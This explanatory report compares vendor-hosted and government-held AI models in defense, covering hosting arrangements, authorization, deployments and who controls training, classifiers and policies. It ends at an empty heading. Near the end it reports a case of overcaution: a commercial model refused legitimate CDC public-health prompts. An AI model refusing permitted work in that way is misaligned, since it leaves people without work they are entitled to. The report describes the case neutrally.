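# Vendor-hosted AI models and government-held model weights in defense

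## What is the difference between calling a vendor's model and holding its weights?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, computer code or commands for other software. Its abilities depend mostly on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the program's output is useful. The largest models have a trillion or more. In practice, the weights are a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, which engineers call inference. Everyone else has to send their questions to someone who has the file.

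A military can pay for a model that the developer runs and reach it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software send requests to another, or it can put a copy of the model's weights on machines it controls. Armed forces do both. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, an older brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to inspect, modify and run, from closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's API. Some developers of closed models now give copies to the cloud companies and contractors that work on classified networks, so much military use falls between these two categories.

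### The path of one request

Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a summary of forty reports about activity at a foreign port.

1. The analyst types the question into an application, which the military or one of its contractors runs. The application adds standing instructions (for instance, to answer only from the attached reports) and usually attaches passages from a database, so the text that reaches the model is far longer than what the analyst typed.
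2. The application sends the whole bundle to the model's API, with the name of the model version it wants and a few settings. If the service is commercial, the bundle travels to a company's data center. On a classified network it stays on that network.
3. Software at the receiving end checks the sender's credentials, records the request and passes it on. Whoever hosts the model runs this step.
4. Filters may examine the request before it gets to the model. Many are classifiers, smaller models that score text for signs of forbidden use. A high score can block the request, alert a person or simply go into a log. The developer, the host or the government may run these filters, depending on the arrangement.
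5. The host's server cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the weights, which sit in the memory of its graphics processors, or GPUs. Out comes a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights stay the same throughout, however many requests pass through them.
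6. More filters may check the answer, under the same operator as in step 4. The military's application then displays it or, if the model is working as an agent, carries out the command it contains.

The filters, together with the instructions and monitoring around them, make up the safety stack, which is only part of what shapes the answer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the US government, lists three layers of protection on the commercial version of the company's model, Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has users agree to a usage policy. The results of training are in the weights, so every copy includes them. The usage policy is a contract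 term that binds the parties who signed it, wherever the machines are. The real-time safeguards work only if somebody operates them, so they depend on who has access to the running system.

The analyst sees very little of this. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, a method for auditing hosted models, write a provider's advertised service as

C = (m, ν, q, φ, E)

where m is the model family, ν the version, q the numerical precision of the weights, φ the settings for generating and serving text, and E the behavior of the API itself, such as how it formats calls to other software. The right weights file settles m and ν. It leaves the host free to round the numbers to a lower precision, which saves memory, or to change how the server picks tokens. A customer on the far side of an API ordinarily gets back only the reply and some metadata that the provider controls. The model name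 in that metadata is therefore a claim by the provider, as Wu and colleagues put it, and carries no cryptographic proof.

### Four arrangements

In a **vendor-hosted service**, the developer or its cloud partner runs everything from the API to the finished answer. This is the quickest way to start and needs almost no customer hardware, but data leave the government's networks and the customer relies on the provider for security and uptime. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, examined what a military could build from Microsoft Azure's ready-made language services. They judged summarizing and drafting directly usable, but had severe concerns about accessibility and operations security.

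A **vendor-operated classified service** runs the model in a government-approved classified cloud and leaves the safety stack with the developer. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the main public example. (The US Department of Defense has used the name Department of War since September 2025.) OpenAI wrote that the deployment would be cloud-only, with no copies on "edge" devices, which are hardware in the field such as a drone's onboard computer. It also wrote that it keeps full discretion over the safety stack, runs and updates the classifiers, and keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. Because this is one party's description, published the day after the deal, it is better evidence of the intended design than of how the system has worked since.

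With a **contractor-hosted static copy**, the developer delivers a finished model, and a cloud provider or defense contractor runs that fixed copy on classified systems. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, this way. The district court treated as undisputed that Anthropic's role ended once it provided the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, and that it could not view the prompts. The one monitoring safeguard left on Claude Gov recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not read, and it could not block anything. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, Anthropic likewise wrote that it could not operate or access any runtime monitoring once a partner had deployed the model. Anthropic had an incentive to understate its access, but the court found its evidence unrebutted, even though the government was the opposing party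 and could have asked its own contractors.

**Government-held weights** are a copy that the government stores and runs itself. It may have licensed the model, downloaded an open-weight one or trained its own. The CSIS brief argues for open models partly on security grounds, since a military that runs a model locally might not need to certify an outside developer, and partly on maintenance grounds. It compares models to aircraft. For a helicopter program worth nearly $70 billion, the US Army turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower and chose the company that handed over the full technical data, so that others could service the helicopters later. A model whose weights only the vendor holds raises the same difficulty, because no competitor can retune or repair it.

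| Arrangement | Who stores the weights | Who runs the machines | Who approves a new version | Who sees the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-hosted service | Developer or its cloud partner | Developer or its cloud partner | Developer decides what to release; the customer can choose among the versions on offer | The host's systems; contract terms limit staff access and reuse |
| Vendor-operated classified service | Operator of the classified cloud | Cloud operator, with the developer running the safety stack | Developer supplies it; government authorizes the system | Government users and the developer's classifiers; cleared developer staff if the terms allow |
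| Contractor-hosted static copy | Cloud provider or defense contractor | Cloud provider or defense contractor | Government, after it and the cloud provider test the model | Government users, and the host if its role requires; the developer does not |
| Government-held weights | Government | Government | Government | Government |

These rows are simplifications. For example, contractors often staff government data centers, and the public terms of classified contracts rarely make clear who may read logs. The columns matter more than the rows because custody of the weights, operation of the machines and authority over updates are separate powers that three different parties can hold. Knowing who hosts a model is therefore not enough to know who controls it. With Claude Gov, Anthropic trained each version, a contractor or cloud company held the weights and ran the servers, and the Pentagon decided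 whether to put a new version into use. Under OpenAI's terms, the model runs in a government-approved classified environment, but the company can still update a classifier that screens inputs and outputs.

Officials have disagreed about this. In March 2026, Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, argued in a memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during military operations. That would be a fair concern about many vendor-hosted services, but the court found no evidence that it applied to a static copy on someone else's servers.

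Announcements seldom make clear which arrangement in the table applies. In May 2026 the Pentagon said that eight companies, including OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the cloud provider Oracle, would deploy AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Michael described the group as a mix of open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure firms. The phrase "on classified networks" fits at least three of the table's four rows.

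### Impact Levels, air gaps and authorization

The Pentagon sorts the information it puts in commercial clouds by Impact Level. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which sets these rules, has four of them:

- Impact Level 2 is unclassified information that needs no special control. Users can reach it over the cloud provider's ordinary internet connection.
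- Impact Level 4 is controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive without being secret.
- Impact Level 5 is controlled information that needs more protection, and includes unclassified national security systems.
- Impact Level 6 is classified information up to Secret.

From Level 4 upward, traffic goes through access points that connect the provider's network to the Pentagon's. The guide covers classification levels only up to Secret. The May 2026 announcement mentions "Impact Level 7", which Breaking Defense calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

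An Impact Level specifies how sensitive the data are and what protection they need, but not who owns the computers. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a Level 6 cloud must be a closed environment connected only to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret material, in a facility approved for classified work and physically separate from the provider's non-government customers. Microsoft runs such a cloud, Azure Government Secret, which is staffed by cleared US citizens and operates from three regions more than 500 miles apart. An analyst's prompt can therefore pass through a company's servers without leaving a secret network.

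That company's share of the security work depends on what the military buys. If the military buys a finished application, DISA makes the provider responsible for everything from the physical network up to the software. If it rents bare servers, the provider looks after the hardware and the military secures the operating system and everything that runs on it. A government could load its own copy of a model onto these rented servers, an arrangement that falls between the last two rows of the table. DISA requires that the military be able to encrypt its stored data with keys that only the military controls, which protects a weights file on a disk. But to run the model, a server ordinarily has to decrypt both weights and prompts in memory, so the military still has to trust whoever operates the hardware.

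People often describe classified networks as air-gapped, but the term's technical definition is stricter than its everyday use. Two systems are air-gapped, by the definition in Josefowitz (2022), *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message on an industry mailing list, if no physical connection links them and data cross only by hand, under human control. A secret network that exchanges files with a less classified one through an automated, guarded gateway does not meet this definition, even though it has no open route to the internet. An administrator has to bring in and install each update to a model on an air-gapped system, as with any other software, because the system cannot update itself (TechTarget, *air gapping*).

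Before any of this runs, the government has to approve it, usually twice. DISA grants the cloud service a provisional authorization, which confirms that it meets the rules for a given Impact Level. The military office that builds something on that cloud then needs an authority to operate (ATO) for its own system, which a designated official grants by accepting the remaining risk. Claude, for example, received authorization for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, which made it eligible for sensitive unclassified work but did not put it into any particular program. Because these approvals are required, the government can keep a service off its network even where it holds no weights and runs no machines.

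*Outpaced*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Carroll, 2026), reports complaints that the ATO process is ineffective, slow and duplicative. The Department of War (2025) had already announced a new framework that relies more on continuous monitoring.

### Ways to acquire a model, and the hardware it needs

How a government acquires a model largely determines whether it calls a vendor's model or holds the weights itself. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the routes for governments in general in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Several of them worked on public models, Singapore's SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus, so they have first-hand experience of building one.

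The cheapest way to start is to buy access to a vendor-hosted model through an API and pay by the token. A government can instead buy a private instance, a dedicated copy that may run inside an approved cloud. With a private instance, the version does not change unexpectedly, and sensitive data stay in a controlled environment. It takes more effort to configure and is economical only with heavy use. A private instance could fall in either of the two middle rows of the table, depending on whether the developer keeps running the safety stack, which a buyer would have to check in the contract.

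A government can train a model from scratch, which gives it control of the data and of everything training puts into the weights, but the cost may be prohibitive. Adapting an open-weight model is far cheaper and still gives the government full control of the adapted weights, but the model retains the effects of someone else's training. Lu and colleagues point out that most models called open-source are really open-weight, and that their developers have not fully disclosed the original data and methods.

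Several routes mix buying and building. A government can license a developer's base model and do the last stage of training itself, on its own data, in a secure facility. It can buy a model and keep only the documents in-house, so that the system answers from passages it finds in a private database. It can also form a partnership, as France and Germany did in November 2025 with the French developer Mistral and the German software company SAP, for a system in European data centers under a board of European nationals. Lu and colleagues expect governments to use several routes at once, often buying first while they build up the staff and machines to do more themselves. They wrote mainly with civilian ministries in mind. A military has an extra reason to care whether it holds the weights, because some of its networks cannot reach a vendor's API.

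Holding the weights is of little use without hardware to run them. Wu and colleagues cite the official deployment guide for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Running the model with 8-bit weights and room for 128,000 tokens of text takes at least 16 Nvidia H200 or H20 GPUs.

Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, which fill about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each. An H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory. A server usually has eight of them, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes, so the weights leave little room for the working memory that long documents take up. Sixteen GPUs have 2,256 gigabytes, which leaves much more room. Smaller models need much less memory, so a force that can accept a weaker model has more choice about where to run it.

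Wu and colleagues observe that requirements like these lead many organizations to use open-weight models through someone else's API. A military may therefore end up as a hosted customer even when it can download the weights for free. Separate networks also raise the cost, because a closed secret network cannot use an unclassified network's processors. A force would need at least 48 GPUs to run this one configuration on its unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, and that number includes no spares in case a server fails.

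## Which arrangements do armed forces use now?

The US military mostly uses commercial models that companies run for it. On unclassified networks, the main example is GenAI.mil, a portal to three companies' chatbots. More than half of the Pentagon's personnel have used the portal. On classified networks, the best-documented deployment is the contractor-hosted static copy of Claude, which the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing by September 2026. Officials have disclosed much less about how the replacements run, or about any open-weight models the Pentagon runs itself. France, NATO and Britain have bought systems meant to keep data on machines under national or alliance control. Chinese military buyers have asked for DeepSeek, an open-weight model.

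| Deployment | Models | Likely arrangement | Strength of the public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil (US, unclassified) | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | Vendor-hosted service | Good for Gemini, thin for the other two |
| Maven, before the 2026 switch | Claude | Contractor-hosted static copy | Strong, from court findings |
| Maven, after the switch | ChatGPT, Grok | Unknown | Officials have named the models only |
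| OpenAI's classified deployment | OpenAI models | Vendor-operated classified service | The company's account and a redacted contract |
| Other classified agreements of May 2026 | Several, open and closed | Unknown | A list of companies |
| US military's own tools | Unnamed "homebrew" models | Probably government-held weights | One official's remark |
| French armed forces | Mistral | Government-held weights or contractor-hosted static copy | An announcement |
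| NATO and British sovereign clouds | Unnamed | Unknown | Contracts for infrastructure |
| Chinese military | DeepSeek and others | Government-held weights or contractor-hosted static copy | Tenders and research papers |

### The July 2025 agreements

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, under which the four firms would help it develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each agreement is worth up to $200 million, for a combined total of up to $800 million.

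Most of what outsiders know about the terms of AI companies' contracts with the Pentagon comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The outlet sued for the records and got more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief it on how those models perform and what may come next, forecast risks, and join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

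The Pentagon may also give the companies test data drawn from military tasks and briefings on missions and threats so that they can refine their models for its problems. A developer can therefore learn much about what the military wants from its next model even if it never sees a prompt sent to the current one.

These are development contracts, and a company could deliver a prototype under any of the four arrangements. The hosting terms come in later amendments. The Intercept obtained OpenAI's amendment for classified networks, dated February 27, 2026, which lets the company place engineers with military commands. That is consistent with the vendor-operated classified service OpenAI has described publicly, but the government blacked out the whole section on system oversight. The government had not yet released the equivalent documents for Google and xAI. Anthropic refused to sign a follow-up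 deal for classified networks without the limits it wanted on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google Cloud's Gemini for Government as its first product. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and ChatGPT and Grok arrived only on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT first went through months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all cleared for Impact Level 5, so they can handle sensitive unclassified data.

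Officials have given conflicting user counts for GenAI.mil. In May 2026 the Pentagon said over 1.3 million people had used it. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that on September 22 James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, raised the count to 1.7 million and said about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day. Those figures would be 57% and 17% of the workforce. Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that weekly count to a top Pentagon official. The number of users in one week can't exceed the number who have ever used the portal, so either the two officials were counting different things or one of them had an old figure.

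Typical use may also be light. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department's May announcement, reports "tens of millions" of prompts over the portal's first five months. If that means 20 to 99 million prompts, the average across 1.3 million people is 15 to 76 each, or roughly 3 to 15 a month. The half million heavy users presumably account for most of the prompts.

Gemini on GenAI.mil is the clearest US case of a vendor-hosted service, because Google develops the model and sells it as a cloud product. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), published in Fortune in April, described the portal as a simple chatbot interface to a commercial model on secure servers, for unclassified work only. ChatGPT and Grok probably work in much the same way. However, the Pentagon has announced their clearance level but not who operates the servers, which can't be inferred from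 the level alone.

The portal also does less than the commercial services it draws on. One official complained in September that GenAI.mil offered no API access and couldn't work inside an email inbox. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this official paid for Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. The official also said, "I can't build agents", although a senior official had said in April that the workforce had used the portal to create 100,000 of them. Perhaps access varies between offices, or the portal's agents are closer to saved instructions than to programs that act across other systems.

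Some offices instead reach commercial models through an intermediary company. Ask Sage, a Virginia company, sells an interface where users can query several approved models and get answers drawn from their own restricted data. German reports that 14,000 teams across 27 federal agencies subscribe and that the Defense Department accounts for about 65% of the company's business. The arrangement depends on where each model behind the interface runs.

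### Maven and the classified networks

The Maven Smart System is Palantir's software for combining intelligence and running operations, and militaries use it to choose targets. Language models are only some of its tools. Public money paid for the platform's development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the US military and its allies (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the number is probably still rising. A wider Marine Corps license took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

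Claude reached classified networks through a 2024 deal in which Palantir ran the software platform and Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran the cloud. The copy deployed there is the static one that the district court examined. On September 10, 2026, Emil Michael said that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, that Maven had switched months earlier, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude, but the reports they link to date from March. Michael's account is more recent than those reports, though he is the official responsible for the switch, and the Pentagon has not published confirmation that the last 10% moved.

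Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. If OpenAI's published terms cover its models inside Maven, then ChatGPT there is a vendor-operated classified service, and the switch changed the arrangement as well as the supplier. OpenAI would run the filters, whereas the previous developer had no access. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has confirmed this arrangement. Even less information is available about Grok. Vincent notes only that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ between workspaces.

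The agreements of May 1, 2026, cover eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) explains that SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI. OpenAI and SpaceX supply closed models, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly supply the clouds that run models, and Google can supply both. Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs, are the likely open-weight suppliers. The list does not show which model runs on which cloud, or who operates the resulting system.

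It was also partly a list of intentions. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already on contract and others were still settling details. The Pentagon did not disclose start dates or payments. Nearly five months later, Mazol still described extending frontier models to the secret network, the top-secret network and special access programs, the most tightly restricted projects, as a future step. Some models were clearly in use on classified systems by then, since Maven had them, but general access of the kind GenAI.mil offers was apparently still to come.

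Other deployments may exist outside these agreements. Breaking Defense mentioned in May that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban on the company. It is not publicly known who hosted the model.

Outsiders are getting less information than before. Senator Warren's July letter criticized the Pentagon for failing to tell Congress and the public how it uses these tools. In the autumn, the Pentagon renamed its central AI office the Super Intelligence Office and redesigned the office's website, which now lists two officials and no other positions. In late November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven program. Given that refusal, the Pentagon seems unlikely to volunteer who can read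 a server's logs.

### Open-weight models inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon has not published a list of the open-weight models it runs itself, and the evidence is indirect. Mazol recalled that when the second Trump administration began, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. The laboratory's best-known tool was NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force opened to its personnel in June 2024. Tools like this were probably government-held, in that a government office built and ran them. Mazol did not name the underlying models or say whether any are still running.

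In May, Michael described open source as "a new effort here at the department". If the earlier tools used open weights, that description seems inaccurate, unless he meant formal agreements with the developers of open models. Military researchers could have downloaded a model long before anyone signed a contract with its developer.

Companies now sell products for doing this on a larger scale. In June 2026 Palantir introduced a product built around Nvidia's open Nemotron models, which US agencies can deploy and control in their own environments, according to *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026). Palantir offers it to agencies in general, so the launch shows only that a military office could buy such a system.

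Cost may push the Pentagon further this way. Cameron Stanley, who heads the central AI office, said in September that a shortage of computing capacity "scares me", and he wanted models sized for each job. Many routine jobs, such as sorting messages or filling in forms, don't need a frontier model, and a small open-weight model needs far less hardware than Kimi K2, which takes 16 GPUs. For now, though, the deployments that officials have disclosed match Toh and Mullins's description of a military that is "by and large renting access".

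### France, NATO, Britain and China

France has gone furthest among US allies in choosing a domestic developer. In January 2026 its armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives all the armed services and several public research bodies access to the company's models, software and services, under the supervision of the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD. The ministry said the systems would run on French infrastructure. The arrangement is a licensed form of government-held weights if the ministry owns and operates that infrastructure, a contractor-hosted static copy if another French company operates it, and something closer to a vendor-operated service if Mistral does. A framework agreement sets terms for later orders, so the announcement is evidence of what French forces may use but not of how much they have installed.

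This deal is separate from the Franco-German partnership with Mistral and SAP. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, and French forces could have run those without any agreement. A contract gives them access to Mistral's closed models and the company's help in adapting them.

Britain and NATO have bought cloud systems from Google, an American company. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract in September 2025, and NATO's communications agency signed a contract in November to support the alliance's training and analysis center in Poland. Both chose the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's hardware and software in a facility the customer selects and can run Google's Gemini models. Google could not remotely access a Gemini model installed there, so the model would be close to a contractor-hosted static copy, but the announcements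 did not specify which models the two customers would run.

Both buyers describe these clouds as sovereign, which in practice means that the customer controls where the data are stored and who can access them. A foreign company can still own the model and supply every update to it. NATO's command for military operations also bought a version of Maven in 2025, so it depends on Palantir in much the same way as the US military does.

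Evidence about China comes mainly from procurement notices, patents and research papers. *Robot Dogs and AI Drone Swarms* (Reuters, 2025) found a dozen tenders from the Chinese military that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival open-weight model from Alibaba. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, showed a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometers per hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

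A tender shows only what a buyer wanted, and an arms maker's demonstration is partly advertising, so this evidence doesn't establish how widely Chinese units use the model. It does suggest that those using it run the weights themselves, since a military unit or contractor can download DeepSeek's weights to a closed network and has little reason to send secret prompts to the company's public service. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on an American model, an early version of Meta's Llama. Llama's license prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce that term once the researchers had the weights.

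### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A military that wants to hold weights without a license from a closed developer has to accept a weaker model. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models as of December 3, based on scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

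How much those months matter depends on how long a military takes to install a model. If open-weight models trail the frontier by *g* months, and approval for a classified network takes *a* months for any model, then on the day of installation an open-weight model is *g* + *a* months behind the frontier and a static copy of the best closed model is *a* months behind. Choosing open weights therefore adds *g* months to the lag. If approval is slow, *a* may well be larger than *g*. GenAI.mil's users waited nearly nine months for ChatGPT and Grok after officials had said they were coming soon, even though the companies were eager to supply these closed models.

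The United States gives up more capability than China does by using open-weight models, because the leading ones are Chinese. Nvidia and Reflection, the likely open-weight suppliers in the May agreements, are both American. If the Pentagon uses only American models, the gap between the best closed model and its best open-weight option is wider than the gap in the overall rankings.

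## Who can change how the model behaves?

Training shapes a model's behavior more than anything else, and the developer nearly always controls the training. Control over the other influences on behavior depends on who runs the system. A developer that operates the safety stack can tighten or loosen a filter without changing the weights. Once the developer has handed over a static copy, it can't change anything until the government accepts a new model. A government that holds the weights can retrain them and run the model without the developer's filters, but it can't easily tell what the original training put into the weights.

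Suppose the analyst with the forty port reports gets a good summary on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday. Perhaps the host switched to a newer model overnight, or someone edited the application's instructions, or a filter became stricter. The analyst would probably see much the same short apology in each case.

### Training and fine-tuning

A developer first trains a model to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skill. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. These refusals are in every copy of the weights, and no administrator can switch them off in a settings menu.

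Users see a training change only as a new version name, if they see it at all. According to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found unrebutted, Anthropic can't patch a Claude model like conventional software and has to train a replacement. A government that holds a static copy therefore receives each change as a complete new model, which it can test and reject. When the vendor hosts the model, it can put the replacement behind the same product name, and an application may switch to it automatically unless the customer has pinned a version.

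Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples, such as a few thousand well-written intelligence summaries. It is far cheaper than the original training. One common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves each large table of weights W as it is and adds a correction:

W′ = W + BA

Training adjusts only B, a tall, narrow table, and A, a short, wide one. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Training produces a small add-on file that the host can load with the model or leave out, and users can't see whether the host has loaded it.

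Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can change how the model behaves. Customers of a vendor-hosted service can do so only if the developer sells fine-tuning, and only within the developer's limits. A contractor that stores a developer's weights may have the technical means, but its license may forbid changes, and making them could damage its business relationship with the developer.

### Instructions, routing, data and tools

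The standing instructions sent with each request are the easiest thing to change. Adding one sentence can make a model more cautious or stop it from speculating about an adversary's intentions. Under all four arrangements, the military or its contractor writes these instructions for its own applications. Whoever runs the server can add more before the text reaches the model, and a customer using the model through an API would have trouble detecting these additions.

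Routing determines which model answers. To save money, an application might send hard questions to a frontier model and easy ones to a small model. A host can do the same behind a single product name. An analyst's summaries could then get worse even though nobody changed any model, and the analyst couldn't see why unless the application showed which model answered.

The military mostly controls the data and tools connected to the model, because the data belong to it. The main exceptions are tools that the host supplies, such as a built-in web search. If someone removes half of the port reports from the database, the model's summary of them changes. If an administrator withdraws an agent's permission to send messages, the agent can't send them, even if the model tries to. Users are more likely to notice these changes, since many applications list the documents behind an answer.

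Some theorists want states to rely on these outer layers. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, list six things a state should control whenever AI supports a decision: which outputs may inform which actions, how tasks reach different models, when versions change, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. In their design, commercial models only produce analysis. State-owned software sends each task to a model, checks the answer against the state's rules, and switches to another supplier if one withdraws. They also point out that a person who approves every action may have little control if a supplier's rules have already narrowed the options.

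Their paper is conceptual, promotes their own framework, and includes no experiments. The design would help the analyst by letting the state's software send the refused request to another company's model. The state still could not overrule a refusal that came from training or from a filter the developer runs.

### Classifiers

A typical classifier gives each request or answer a score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 blocks more requests without changing the main model or the classifier.

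Small changes in a filter's threshold can matter at military scale. If a command sent 200,000 legitimate requests a day and a stricter threshold raised the share wrongly blocked from 0.1% to 1%, the number blocked each day would rise from 200 to 2,000. Pinning the model version would not prevent this, because it ordinarily fixes the weights but not the filters around them. For this reason, Wei and Shu count changes to a safety stack or to moderation rules as "version drift", alongside changes to the model.

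A user whose request is blocked often can't tell whether a classifier or the model itself blocked it, and a user can't see a classifier that only writes to a log. Developers can also set filters differently for different customers. Anthropic, for example, offers "reduced blocking classifiers" to security professionals who qualify for its Cyber Verification Program, so two customers can send the same prompt to the same model and get different results.

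### The usage policy

A usage policy does not directly affect a model's output, but a customer that breaks it gives the developer grounds to end the contract. If the developer also runs the classifiers, it can enforce some of the policy by blocking requests. Without access to the running system, the developer has to trust the customer to follow the policy.

The Pentagon has tried to make these policies uniform. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

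### The matrix of control

| What can change | Would the user see it? | Vendor-hosted service | Vendor-operated classified service | Contractor-hosted static copy | Government-held weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | As a new version name, if at all | Developer | Developer | Developer, until delivery | Original developer, or the government if it trained the model |
| Fine-tuning | Not unless the host discloses it | Developer; customer if the developer offers it | Developer; government by agreement | Developer before delivery; host or government if the license allows | Government, within any license |
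| System instructions | Rarely | Customer; host can add more | Government; developer or host can add more | Government and contractor | Government |
| Classifiers | Blocks, but not their cause | Developer or its cloud partner | Developer | Host or government | Government |
| Routing | Only if the application names the model | Customer between products; host within one | Government between products; developer or host within one | Government and contractor | Government |
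| Data and tools | Often | Customer; host for built-in tools | Government | Government and contractor | Government |
| Usage policy | No direct effect on output | Contract; developer can block or suspend | Contract; developer can check and block | Contract alone | License, if there is one |

The biggest difference between the columns is in the classifier row. When a model moves from a vendor-hosted service to a static copy, the developer loses control of the filters, but control of the training stays the same. The matrix shows who usually holds each control, though a contract can assign any of them differently.

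### Claude Gov and the CDC

Claude Gov is the best test of the static-copy column because a court examined it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company was the first frontier AI company to build custom models for national security customers (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic trained it to work with classified material that the commercial version might refuse to handle, and gave it different guardrails.

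All of that happened before delivery. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested each version without supervision from Anthropic, which only responded to their feedback. A military office that disliked a trained refusal could complain, but it had to wait for a different model.

The remaining safeguards were a monitor and a usage policy. The monitor could only log risk scores, which Anthropic couldn't read. The usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court found that these limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

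These findings come from an August 2026 order in Anthropic's favor. But in September a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The refusals may have happened because questions about dangerous diseases can look like attempts to misuse them, though the court did not give a reason. The CDC couldn't fix this alone, so Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Anthropic later told the Pentagon in an email that the issue was "almost resolved".

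Government lawyers cited the episode repeatedly in the Anthropic case. The court saw no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The refusals are still a good example of how a vendor's choices can interrupt legitimate government work without any dispute or bad intent. The court attributed them to the choice of the commercial model over Claude Gov, but that doesn't establish whether they came from training or from a classifier. Anthropic could loosen a classifier for one customer, while changing a trained refusal might require another model.

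### OpenAI's February 2026 agreement

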